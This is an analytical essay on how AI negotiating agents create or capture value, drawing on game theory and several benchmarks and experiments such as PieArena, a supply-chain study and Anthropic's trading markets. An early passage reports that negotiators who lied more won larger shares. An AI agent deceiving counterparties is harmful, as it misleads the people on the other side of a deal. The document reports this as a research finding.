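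Some behaviour associated with a larger share has no obvious connection with creating value. In 3,270 deals over several issues, negotiators who lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share, with a gain of about 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference in lying. Calculating more accurately than the opponent made no detectable difference. Language models judged what counted as a lie, and the analysis shows only a correlation. Because it covers only how completed deals were divided, it leaves open whether lying reduced the total value or prevented agreement.

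AgenticPay offers less evidence on this question because each model plays both the buyer and the seller. A difference between BuyerScore and SellerScore therefore shows which role did better, not which model would win against another. The ranking of one pair of models does depend on the welfare measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on average normalised welfare (0.43 to 0.41) but lower on GlobalScore (34.8 to 35.6), although the GlobalScore gap is within the variation between repeated runs.

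### What changes when one party replaces its agent

A ranking does not tell an owner, or anyone else, what will happen if the owner switches to a better agent. For that we need the two parties' surpluses before and after the switch. Since joint surplus is just their sum,

own gain = change in joint surplus + loss to the other party

This is arithmetic rather than a published index, and it holds for any two outcomes. The change in joint surplus is the value created, or destroyed if negative. The other party's loss is the value captured. With more than two parties, the value captured is the combined loss of all the others.

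Suppose two parties each have a surplus of 30, and one of them replaces its agent. The table shows three possible results, with the party that made the change listed first.

| New surpluses | Own gain | Value created | Value captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 and 25 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 35 and 15 | 5 | −10 | 15 |
| 40 and 35 | 10 | 15 | −5 |

If the owner ends with 55 and the other party with 25, the owner gains 25, of which 20 is new value and 5 comes from the other party. If they end with 35 and 15, the owner gains 5 at the other party's expense, but the other party loses 15, so total value falls by 10. An agent could cause such a loss by answering a good offer with a counteroffer that improves a term for its owner but harms the other party more. If they end with 40 and 35, the agent creates 15 and its owner receives only 10, so the captured amount is -5. The owner gains in all three cases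 and therefore has reason to make the switch.

The calculation must include failed negotiations, with a surplus of zero for everyone. Suppose the new agent gets 55 and 25 in six negotiations out of ten but bargains so hard that the other four collapse. The averages are then 33 and 15. The owner still gains 3, but the other party loses 15, so the pair loses 12. If only completed deals were counted, the agent would appear to add 20 per deal. In PieArena, models without the harness reached a deal in 78.9% to 96.5% of negotiations, depending on the model, so this correction can matter.

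The amounts are also net of losses. If one agent finds a trade worth 30 but wastes 10 on a badly judged demand, and another finds a trade worth 20 and wastes nothing, both are credited with creating 20. Only the record of offers can distinguish them.

### When both parties upgrade

A new agent's effect depends on its opponent, so the calculation has to cover both weak and strong opponents. The invented results below show every combination of weak and strong agents for Ada and Bo. Each cell gives Ada's surplus, then Bo's, with the total in brackets.

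| | Bo's agent is weak | Bo's agent is strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's agent is weak** | 30, 30 (60) | 20, 50 (70) |
| **Ada's agent is strong** | 55, 25 (80) | 38, 36 (74) |

When both have upgraded, the total is 14 higher than at the start. How much of that gain appears to come from Ada's upgrade depends on who upgrades first, even though the agents and the final result are the same either way. If Ada goes first, the total rises from 60 to 80, and Bo's upgrade then lowers it to 74, so she appears to have created 20 and he appears to have destroyed 6. If Bo goes first, he appears to have created 10 and Ada only 4.

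The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, resolves this by averaging each participant's contribution over every possible order. We can apply the same averaging to all three parts of the identity.

| Upgrade | Own gain | Value created | Value captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada upgrades first | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Ada upgrades second | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| **Ada's average** | **21.5** | **12** | **9.5** |
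| Bo upgrades first | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Bo upgrades second | 11 | −6 | 17 |
| **Bo's average** | **15.5** | **2** | **13.5** |

The averages for value created add up to 14, the full change in the total. They also account for what each person ends up with. Ada gains 21.5 from her own upgrade and loses 13.5 because of Bo's, so her amount rises from 30 to 38. Bo gains 15.5 from his upgrade and loses 9.5 because of Ada's, so he ends up with 36.

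The Shapley value is the only attribution method that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, participants with identical effects get equal credit, a participant who changes nothing gets none, and a participant's credit in two games combined is the sum of its credits in each. Someone who rejects one of these conditions may prefer another method. With two possible agents per party, each added party also doubles the number of combinations to test, so ten parties have 1,024.

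An average over orders is useful for sharing credit after the fact, but it doesn't answer Bo's question once Ada has upgraded. His upgrade would then lower the total by 6 but gain him 11, so he will probably go ahead. His average contribution to the total is positive only because the average includes an order that didn't happen.

### Why ratings miss the difference

A win rate cannot distinguish the 55 and 25 deal from the 35 and 15 deal. If winning means getting more than half of the total value, the party that replaced its agent wins both. Its share is also nearly the same, at 69% in the first deal and 70% in the second, so a rating based on share would rank the agent that destroyed 10 slightly above the one that created 20.

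Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. Zhu and colleagues use a related method that predicts pie shares instead of wins. Leaving out their adjustments for role and for who speaks first, A's expected share against B is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

where θ is each model's estimated skill. Without the harness, GPT-5 has an overall rating of 0.222 and ERNIE 4.5 has −0.357, so GPT-5 should get about 64% of the pie when they meet. Only the difference between the ratings matters. Every model could become better at finding joint gains, or worse, without any change in the ratings, because the two shares in each deal always add up to 1.

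A scoring rule can even erase the difference in joint payoff between cooperation and defection. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition in which 944 AI agents played four games, including a three-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. Whoever had the highest total score, including anyone tied for it, received +1, and everyone else received −1. Three players who always cooperated would therefore each receive +1, as would three who always defected. The competition's ratings and cumulative rewards often diverged, but both were based on these wins and losses, so neither measured how much the players earned together. One team's trained agents came to defect constantly in this game. *MINDGAMES* attributes that to training on too narrow a range of opponents, but the scoring rule would also have given them the same reward for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation.

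Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting both parties' surpluses for each pairing. Zhu and colleagues ran every model against itself and every other model in both roles, and recorded the total surplus as well as each party's share. Such data could fill a table like Ada and Bo's for many pairs of models, although the estimate in each cell would be uncertain with only six negotiations per pairing and role.

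### What the identity leaves out

Like normalised welfare, the identity depends on who is counted. If the deal at 55 and 25 also left outsiders 25 worse off, the new agent would have destroyed 5 instead of creating 20.

It also requires knowing the parties' true payoffs. Benchmark designers know these because they assign them, but a real negotiator has reason to understate how much a deal is worth to them. If the other party reported a surplus of 15 in the 35 and 15 deal but actually had 25, the new agent captured 5 and destroyed nothing. A constant understatement would cancel out when we compare surpluses before and after the switch, but a party facing a tougher agent may understate its surplus by more.

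Even honest reports can mislead when the parties disagree about the facts. In PieArena's licensing scenario, an inventor and a firm agree on an upfront payment and a bonus due only if regulators approve the invention. The inventor thinks approval is much more likely than the firm does. If she puts the chance at 60% and the firm at 10%, a bonus of 100 is worth 60 to her and costs the firm 10, so it appears to create 50. That gain comes from their disagreement about the odds, and at least one of them is wrong. The bonus only moves money from the firm to the inventor, so it creates no real value unless it also changes how they behave or shares a risk that one of them bears more easily.

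The value created also leaves out effort unless we subtract its cost. If the better agent in the 55 and 25 deal costs its owner 8 to run, and the other party spends another 8 defending itself, the value created falls from 20 to 4. AgenticPay's scores fall by 1% for each extra round but do not account for the cost of computation. PieArena limits the number of rounds, but its pie does not account for the cost of the harness's extra steps.

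## What stronger negotiating agents do to total gains and their division

The most optimistic case for AI negotiators rests largely on their lowering the costs of negotiating, which benchmark scores mostly leave out. Many deals that would benefit both sides never happen because finding a partner, settling the terms and enforcing them would cost more than the deal is worth. Cheap agents could make these deals possible, which would raise total welfare even if the agents bargained no better than people do.

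### The Coasean argument

The argument goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, whose 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost" examined disputes between neighbours. Suppose a printing firm could earn 100 by running its presses at night, and the noise would cost the woman next door 60 in lost sleep. If the law allows the noise, the presses run, because she would pay at most 60 to stop them. If the law gives her a right to quiet, the firm pays her between 60 and 100 for permission, and the presses still run. The law affects who ends up richer, but bargaining leads to the higher total in both cases.

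This works only if the expenses of bargaining, which economists call *transaction costs*, are low. If each side needed legal help costing 25, the firm and its neighbour would have to spend 50 to gain 40, so they would not negotiate and would forgo the gain. If agents did the same work for 2 each, the pair would have a net gain of 36.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) cites Shahidi and colleagues (2025) for the idea of a "Coasean Singularity", in which AI agents cut transaction costs so far that self-interested parties can reach efficient agreements tailored to each case. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) applies the idea to creative work. A creator's material would stay private by default, and agents would find interested users, negotiate a price within preset terms and enforce the licence by controlling access. A photographer could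 then license a single picture for a few pounds, which would be too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

Coase's result also depends on conditions that easier negotiation does not provide. *Why Transaction Cost Economics Failed and How to Fix It* (2024) stresses that he gave well-defined property rights a decisive role. If nobody knows whether the firm may make noise at night, it is unclear who should pay whom. The parties must also keep their word. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* points out that promises between AI agents may be only cheap talk, because an owner can create or shut down an agent at will, leaving it without a lasting reputation to protect. Everyone affected must also take part, because a second neighbour whom nobody consulted could lose more than the firm and the first neighbour gain. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* itself warns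 that agent markets can fail through miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

Even when these conditions hold, the expected division can determine whether a deal happens. *Transaction Costs* (2020) explains that each side has to pay its bargaining costs before the two divide the surplus. Suppose negotiating now costs the firm and its neighbour 10 each. Together they would spend 20 to gain 40, so negotiating makes sense for the pair. But if the firm's agent is good enough to hold the neighbour to 5 of the 40, she would lose 5 by negotiating, so she doesn't start, and the firm loses the deal too. Cheaper agents make this less likely by reducing her costs, while a stronger agent for the firm makes it more likely by reducing her share.

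### Nine models in a supply chain

A market can get closer to Coase's ideal if its agents find better terms as well as negotiate at lower cost. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tests this with a seller who makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer who resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and neither earns anything if they fail to agree. The prompts explain the profit formulas but not the best strategy.

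Like the price in AgenticPay, the payment cancels when we add the two profits:

joint profit = 60 × expected sales − 30 × quantity

Only the quantity affects joint profit. When demand is high, the best order is 80 units, which yields a joint profit of about 2,160. When demand is low, it is 40 units, which yields about 960. Ordering 60 as a compromise would lower joint profit by about 370 in either case. A buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend it is low, since the seller may then accept less. In Liang and Xu's equilibrium benchmark, the two sides still choose almost exactly the best quantity and settle in 1.25 rounds on average.

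In the core experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with a copy of themselves 240 times, for 2,160 negotiations. Variations on the design brought the total to 9,840. In the table, efficiency is the joint profit achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The "Efficiency after delay" column also deducts the cost of delay.

| Tier | Agreement | Efficiency | Rounds | Efficiency after delay | Loss-making deals |
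|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All | 98.9% | 95.4% | 2.98 | 66.2% | 6.5% |

Before accounting for delay, stronger models created more total value. Most of the difference comes from two weak models, GPT-4o-mini at 84.6% and Qwen2.5-14B at 89.8%. The third baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 98.7%, as much as some flagships. It is the only one of the three that can reason before answering, but the other two are also the oldest models in the test, so the experiment cannot show whether reasoning made the difference. Either way, the gain in total value came mainly from passing a threshold of competence.

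The same two models accounted for nearly all the deals in which one side accepted terms that would lose it money, although the prompts told them to reject such terms. GPT-4o-mini made such a deal in 36.2% of its negotiations. Usually the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from sales. These errors accounted for only about an eighth of the missing joint profit, since a bad payment mostly moves money from one side to the other. Nearly two thirds of the missing profit came from the wrong terms in otherwise sound deals, and about a quarter from failures to agree.

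Liang and Xu attribute 66% of the explained variation in efficiency to capability, measured by tier, but only 8% of the explained variation in the buyer's share. The explained variation is small in both cases. For efficiency, all the factors together explain about 7% of the variation, with capability accounting for about 5 percentage points. The analysis also excludes failed and loss-making deals, where weak models did worst, so it probably understates how much capability affects total gains.

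### The cost of longer negotiations

To measure the loss from delay, Liang and Xu gave each side a patience number between 0 and 1 and multiplied its profit by that number once for every round after the first. A deal in the third round is therefore worth 81% of its face value to a side with a patience of 0.9, and 16% to a side with a patience of 0.4. The agents lost between 21% and 34% of the best possible surplus to delay, depending on how patient the two sides were. Including poor terms and failed deals, they lost between 25% and 39%.

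The flagship models took the longest to agree, and their advantage disappeared once delay was penalized. Qwen3-Max achieved 98.7% efficiency before the delay penalty but 50.8% after it, lower than any baseline model's score. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took only 2.45 rounds on average, kept 79.3%.

Whether these stronger models raise welfare thus depends on how much value is lost with each round. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu describe their discounting as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses. Such discounting would be more realistic for a company in which a manager has to approve each offer. When they removed discounting from the prompts and the payoffs, the average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, but efficiency did not change significantly. Letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer before each move shortened negotiations without significantly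 changing the split or efficiency before losses from delay.

Longer talks can create value or help one side claim more of it. Liang and Xu interpret the flagships' extra rounds as a search for better terms, which would create value. But they also found that GPT-5.2 held out longer when selling to GPT-5-mini than GPT-5-mini did when selling to GPT-5.2, and that this got GPT-5.2 a larger share.

### When one side has the stronger model

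Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles, which shows what happens when only one party upgrades. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit.

| | GPT-5-mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 35.2% | 37.9% |

Each party got a larger share of the profit when it used GPT-5.2, whatever model the other side used. Total profit changed much less. Mixed pairs achieved 96.8% of the best possible joint profit and same-model pairs 96.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

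We can use these figures to estimate how much of the gain from each upgrade was new value and how much was taken from the other side. GPT-5.2 reached 98.2% efficiency when negotiating with a copy of itself, which implies about 94% for GPT-5-mini. Multiplying efficiency by share gives the approximate amount each side received, as a percentage of the best possible joint profit. For mixed pairs, we use the average of the two models' efficiencies.

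| Who uses GPT-5.2 | Buyer gets | Seller gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 39 | 55 | 94 |
| Buyer only | 51 | 46 | 97 |
| Seller only | 34 | 63 | 97 |
| Both | 37 | 61 | 98 |

A buyer who upgrades alone gains about 11 points, of which 8 come from the seller and 3 are new value. If both upgrade, the total is 4 points higher than at the start, but the buyer is about 2 points worse off. The buyer still has a reason to upgrade, because keeping GPT-5-mini against a GPT-5.2 seller would be worse. These are rough estimates from averages, and the buyer's 2-point loss is too small to rely on, but the transfers from one-sided upgrades are much larger.

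General capability was a weaker predictor of the winner when the models came from different companies. When Gemini 3 Pro negotiated with GPT-5.2, it took 54.3% of the joint profit as buyer and 57.0% as seller. Qwen3-Max, also a flagship, kept only 27.3% on average when selling to the other two. It also lowered the total gains as seller. Efficiency was 91.9% when it sold to GPT-5.2 and 94.0% to Gemini, compared with more than 98% when either of them sold to Qwen.

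Gemini's opening offers claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus but proposed a quantity close to the best one. It could do both because the game separates quantity from payment, so a negotiator can demand a better price without reducing the order. Lax and Sebenius's dilemma is harder to escape when the same term affects both the total gains and their division, or when a tough demand makes the other side leave.

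### Patience as a bargaining tool

Patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share, far more than capability did. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers explains why it matters. Suppose both sides know everything and can bargain for as long as they like. Let x be the share the buyer gets when it makes the offer, and y the share the seller gets when the seller makes it. The buyer must offer the seller as much as it would get by refusing and making its own offer a round later. That is y multiplied by the seller's patience, δ_S. The same reasoning applies to the seller's offer, with δ_B for the buyer's patience:

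x = 1 − δ_S · y and y = 1 − δ_B · x

Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − δ_S) / (1 − δ_B · δ_S)

In equilibrium, a buyer with patience 0.9 who makes the first offer to a seller with patience 0.4 gets 94% of the surplus. If we swap the two values, the buyer gets 16%. In Liang and Xu's version, where the buyer's demand is private, the equilibrium averages are about 91% for the more patient buyer and 13% for the less patient one. Language models playing the buyer got 70.9% when more patient and 40.2% when less patient, so patience raised their share, but by less than in equilibrium.

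In ordinary bargaining, patience reflects how much a person loses by waiting, but the owner of an AI agent can write any level of patience into its prompt. Liang and Xu found that when a seller's true patience was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average if the prompt gave it as 0.9. The best setting for buyers was less predictable, and some models did better when the prompt understated the buyer's patience.

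Both agents could see the patience settings, and the experiment changed only one side's setting at a time. If both owners exaggerate their patience, much of the advantage may cancel. The negotiations may also take longer. They averaged 3.39 rounds when both sides had a patience of 0.9, but 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4. An owner whom delay really harms could therefore end up worse off when both sides exaggerate, even though changing the setting is free.

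### Trading real belongings

Unlike the supply-chain agents, which received exact payoff formulas, the agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had to learn people's preferences from a short conversation. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops Claude, let agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person about what to trade and at what price, and the agents then negotiated without consulting anyone. Each agent had $100 to spend.

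Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants learned of this difference only after completing a survey. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000.

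Opus agents negotiated better prices than Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic cautions that these estimates may be too high if Opus agents also found better opportunities, because the experiment did not randomise which deals took place.

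These price differences measure capture, and they nearly cancel when both sides use the stronger model. By these estimates, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides would raise the price by only 23 cents.

The number of deals is closer to a measure of value creation. In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals on average when Opus represented them. But the agents were competing for the same goods, so some of the extra deals may have replaced ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made. The market totals don't suggest that stronger agents make more deals overall. The real market, in which everyone had Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199, although one of those was also all Opus.

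More deals don't always create more value. For example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Such mistakes don't show up in prices or deal counts. Estimating total surplus would require knowing how much each person valued each item.

The participants who got worse prices did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, participants gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. They could compare their results from all four markets when they answered, which an ordinary customer could not do.

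Anthropic takes this as a warning that people with weaker agents might not realise they are worse off. A less worrying explanation is that someone who wanted a bicycle may have cared more about getting it than about paying a few dollars extra. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference in satisfaction. Either way, people who do not notice that their agent gets worse prices have little reason to replace it.

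Instructions mattered much less than the model. Sellers who asked their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more for their items, but almost all of that came from higher asking prices in the interviews. Buyers who did the same did not pay less. The strong effect of prompted patience in the supply-chain study is consistent with this, because changing the patience number gave the agent a different objective and told its opponent about it, whereas an instruction to be aggressive left the agent to work out how.

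### What agents do not know about their owners

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel five months after the first report, measured directly what people wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and agents traded the books for them after a five-minute chat about what they liked to read. Each person also ranked ten books, and their ranking matched the agent's on the order of 61% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

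Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. Suppose Ann has a novel and Ben has a biography, and each prefers the book they have, but both agents have these preferences backwards. The agents will swap the books and count the trade as a gain, but both owners will be worse off. Better bargaining would not help and might make the swap quicker.

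The Coasean argument is limited by how well agents understand what people want. Lower transaction costs make it easier to reach agreements that match the agents' beliefs about people's preferences, but errors in those beliefs limit how much value the market can produce. Interviewing people for longer could therefore raise total welfare more than using a stronger negotiator.

Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in Project Deal, an agent's model affected its negotiating outcomes more than its instructions did. A better outcome for one agent can still come at another's expense, as it did with prices in Project Deal.

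### Unequal access to strong agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the spread of AI agents as an opportunity for unprecedented coordination and a source of greater inequality. Both can happen at once. Liang and Xu describe a 2026 study by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models were more inclined than people to reach agreement, which raised efficiency but may also have increased inequality.

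A weaker agent can help or hurt its owner, depending on whether the deal would have happened without agents. Suppose a sale would create a surplus of 40, but negotiating it in person would cost too much. A seller whose weaker agent gets only 12 of the 40 is still better off than with no sale. If she would have made the sale anyway and received 20, the same agent leaves her 8 worse off. Unequal agents are therefore more worrying in markets where people already trade successfully, such as housing or used cars, than in those where bargaining used to be too expensive. As an example of the second kind, Liang and Xu cite Walmart, which uses agents from Pactum to negotiate minor purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers. Companies often cannot afford to negotiate such contracts one by one.

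Project Deal cannot show which case its Haiku users were in, because no version of the market had people negotiating for themselves. Among the participants who answered the question, 46% said they would pay for an agent like theirs, which suggests that many valued the service. But people who always had weaker agents would lose a little on each trade, and those losses could add up.

The supply-chain results suggest that wider access to stronger models would raise total gains up to a point. Replacing GPT-4o-mini on both sides with a model as good as Gemini 2.5 Flash would raise efficiency from 84.6% to 98.7%. Hardly any surplus would then remain in this game, so a still stronger model could do little except save time or change the split. In harder negotiations, such as the job offers in PieArena, capable models have more left to gain.

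Giving everyone the same model would not remove all the differences in results. Liang and Xu cite work by Imas and colleagues (2025), who held the model fixed and found that agents' results inherited and amplified differences between the people who wrote their prompts. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between this result and its own finding about instructions. Its participants were all Anthropic employees and had Claude turn their answers into prompts, which may have hidden differences that would appear among the wider public.

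Weaker agents can get some protection even when the two sides use unequal models. Liang and Xu recommend automatic checks on both sides' profits before an agent running on a weak model can sign a contract. Such checks could have stopped the loss-making deals that the baseline models accepted in 19.2% of their negotiations. They would not have helped Qwen3-Max when it sold to Gemini, because Qwen3-Max nearly always made a profit, even though it kept only 21% of the surplus on average.

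## How fuller information can destroy gains from trade

The book-trading agents in Project Swap fell short mainly because they had too little information about their own owners. Information about the other side has a less certain effect. A buyer's agent that learns what a seller would accept can propose a deal that suits both, but it can also work out how hard to bargain.

### Deciding alone and deciding together

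Free information cannot hurt someone who decides alone and uses it well. A walker who hears a weather forecast can still do whatever she would have done without it, so at worst the forecast is useless. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) credits this argument to David Blackwell (1953). The argument works because the rain does not depend on whether the walker hears the forecast. Other people may change their behavior when someone becomes better informed, so information can benefit one person without benefiting the group, a point the paper credits to Jack Hirshleifer.

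Suppose a flood will destroy the harvest on one of two farms, and neither farmer knows which. A farmer's welfare is 10 with a full harvest, 8 with half a harvest and 0 with none. If they agree beforehand to share the surviving harvest, each gets 8. Without the agreement, each has an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5, so both sign. But if an accurate forecast reaches both farmers before they sign, the farmer whose farm is safe refuses to share, and total welfare falls from 16 to 10. Before learning what the forecast was, both farmers would have preferred not to get one.

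### Why private information blocks some trades

Secrecy can also prevent worthwhile sales. A sale creates value when the buyer values the object more than it costs the seller to part with it, but each side knows only its own figure and has a reason to misstate it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under fairly general conditions no bargaining procedure can secure every such sale. The theorem assumes that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, and that each could fall anywhere in its own range, with the two ranges overlapping. It also assumes that both sides take part voluntarily, nobody else adds money, and the traders play an equilibrium.

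The proof covers every possible procedure because of the *revelation principle*. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a broker could ask both traders for their true figures, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. Neither trader would gain by lying to the broker, because a trader who could gain that way could also have gained by playing the original game differently. It is therefore enough to show that no broker who gets honest answers can arrange every worthwhile sale.

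Garratt and Pycia explain that each trader needs a reward for reporting their value or cost truthfully, and that the gains from trade cannot cover both rewards. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, making every worthwhile sale would create average gains of 1/6. Each trader's reward would also have to average 1/6, so an outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6, which is the subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate. This obstacle to Coase's result would remain even if negotiation cost nothing.

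The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2, which either side may refuse, produces every worthwhile sale. The theorem also covers only one buyer and one seller. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a long line of work showing that the loss disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

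### Two strategic traders in a double auction

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a procedure in which the buyer and the seller submit sealed prices. In the version used here, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, and otherwise they don't trade. The buyer's value v and the seller's cost c are again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

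If both sides simply submitted their true figures, they would make every worthwhile trade. But the buyer can get a lower price by bidding less than v. To find how much less, suppose the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, so that asks are spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12. When the buyer raises her bid b slightly, she wins a few extra trades worth v − b each. She also pays half of the increase in every trade she would have made anyway, and the chance of such a trade is proportional to b − 1/4. At the best bid, the gain and the cost balance:

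v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, so b = 2v/3 + 1/12

The same reasoning for the seller leads back to the ask we started with, so each strategy is a best response to the other. (Buyers with values below 1/4 never trade in this equilibrium, so their bids don't matter.) The bid reaches the ask only if

2v/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2c/3 + 1/4, which means v − c ≥ 1/4

A buyer who values a good at 0.7 bids 0.55, and a seller with a cost of 0.5 asks for 0.58. They don't trade, although a sale would have created gains of 0.2.

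*Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford 2015) reports that strategic traders make a deal 9/32 of the time, while honest ones would make one half the time. The strategic traders' combined gain averages 9/64 instead of 1/6, so they obtain 27/32 (about 84%) of the possible gains. They miss nearly half of the worthwhile trades, but only those that would have produced the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no voluntary procedure does better with these values and costs, so changing the auction's rules would not recover the loss.

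The calculation also covers the case where only one trader is strategic. If the seller always asks for exactly c, the buyer does best by bidding two thirds of her value. The table gives average gains.

| Pair | Buyer | Seller | Total | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 100% |
| Strategic buyer, honest seller | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.148 | 89% |
| Both strategic | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 | 84% |

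When the buyer becomes strategic, it gains 0.028 and the seller loses 0.046. When both are strategic, each does worse than if both were honest. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* also describes this conflict between individual and joint interest. Possajennikov and Saran (2023) point out in *(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players* that adding honest traders to a market improves efficiency directly, but strategic traders may bid differently in response, so the overall effect is ambiguous. In their experiment with human subjects, efficiency was no lower when honest traders were present.

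More strategic thinking can also increase trade. Crawford replaces equilibrium with traders who think a limited number of steps ahead. A level-1 trader plays a best response to an opponent who is assumed to name a price at random, and a level-2 trader plays a best response to a level-1 trader. Two level-1 traders make a deal only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/2, so they get only half of the possible gains. Two level-2 traders need a gap of only about 1/6 and get more than 90% of the gains, which is more than in equilibrium. Level-1 traders demand too much because they expect too much of the other side. Level-2 traders concede more because they expect a tough opponent.

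### Traders with no strategy

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that submitted random prices. When the market prevented these "zero-intelligence" traders from buying above their values or selling below their costs, it achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. They concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, regardless of the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning.

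Gode and Sunder's random traders show that a market can achieve high welfare without skilled participants if its rules are forgiving enough. Their traders could keep submitting prices, so two who missed a deal might still make one later. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reproduces the original results and finds that they depend crucially on a subtle assumption about the market's rules. The results don't mean that random traders are better for welfare than strategic ones. In the sealed auction above, each side names one price. If the buyer picked a random bid between 0 and her value, and the seller a random ask between his cost and 1, they would get only 23% of the possible gains.

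### Ten models and three levels of disclosure

If both traders knew v and c, Myerson and Satterthwaite's obstacle would disappear, because the traders could always find a price that suits both. But each would also know exactly how much the other could concede. Erdogan and colleagues tested how AI agents respond to this knowledge, using ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. In the main experiments, each model dealt with copies of itself and was told to maximise its own gain. The researchers changed what each agent knew while keeping the markets and rules the same.

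| Setting | Least information | Coarse information adds | Full information adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade: two agents swap two resources | Own values | Which resource the other prefers | The other's exact values |
| Bargaining: one seller, one buyer, one item | Own cost or value | Confirmation that a profitable price exists | The other's exact cost or value |
| Auction: three sellers, three buyers | Own cost or value | Order of buyers by value and of sellers by cost | Everyone's exact cost or value |

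The study used 90 markets for trade, 15 pairs of costs and values for bargaining, and 30 markets for auctions. The auction had a single round of sealed bids and asks. It matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. Each pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the bid met the ask.

Three measures separate finding a good deal from completing it. *Realised performance*, W, is normalised welfare with no trade as the baseline, except in bargaining, where it is the normalised Nash product. *Candidate quality*, Q, is the score of the best offer that either agent proposed and that would have left neither worse off. The realisation gap is the difference between them:

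L = Q − W

In the auctions, where traders don't take turns making offers, Q is the score that would result if every profitable pair the auction matched had traded, even when the bid was too low. Q stayed above 99% for every model under both coarse and full information. This is not a demanding test, because Q is perfect whenever the submitted prices are in the same order as the true values and costs.

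### Where full information lowered total gains

The table gives realised performance as a percentage of the maximum, for the models with the clearest results.

| Setting | Model | Coarse | Full | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 | −35.3 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 | −30.5 |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 78 | −19 |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 | −7.9 |
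| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 | −1.6 |
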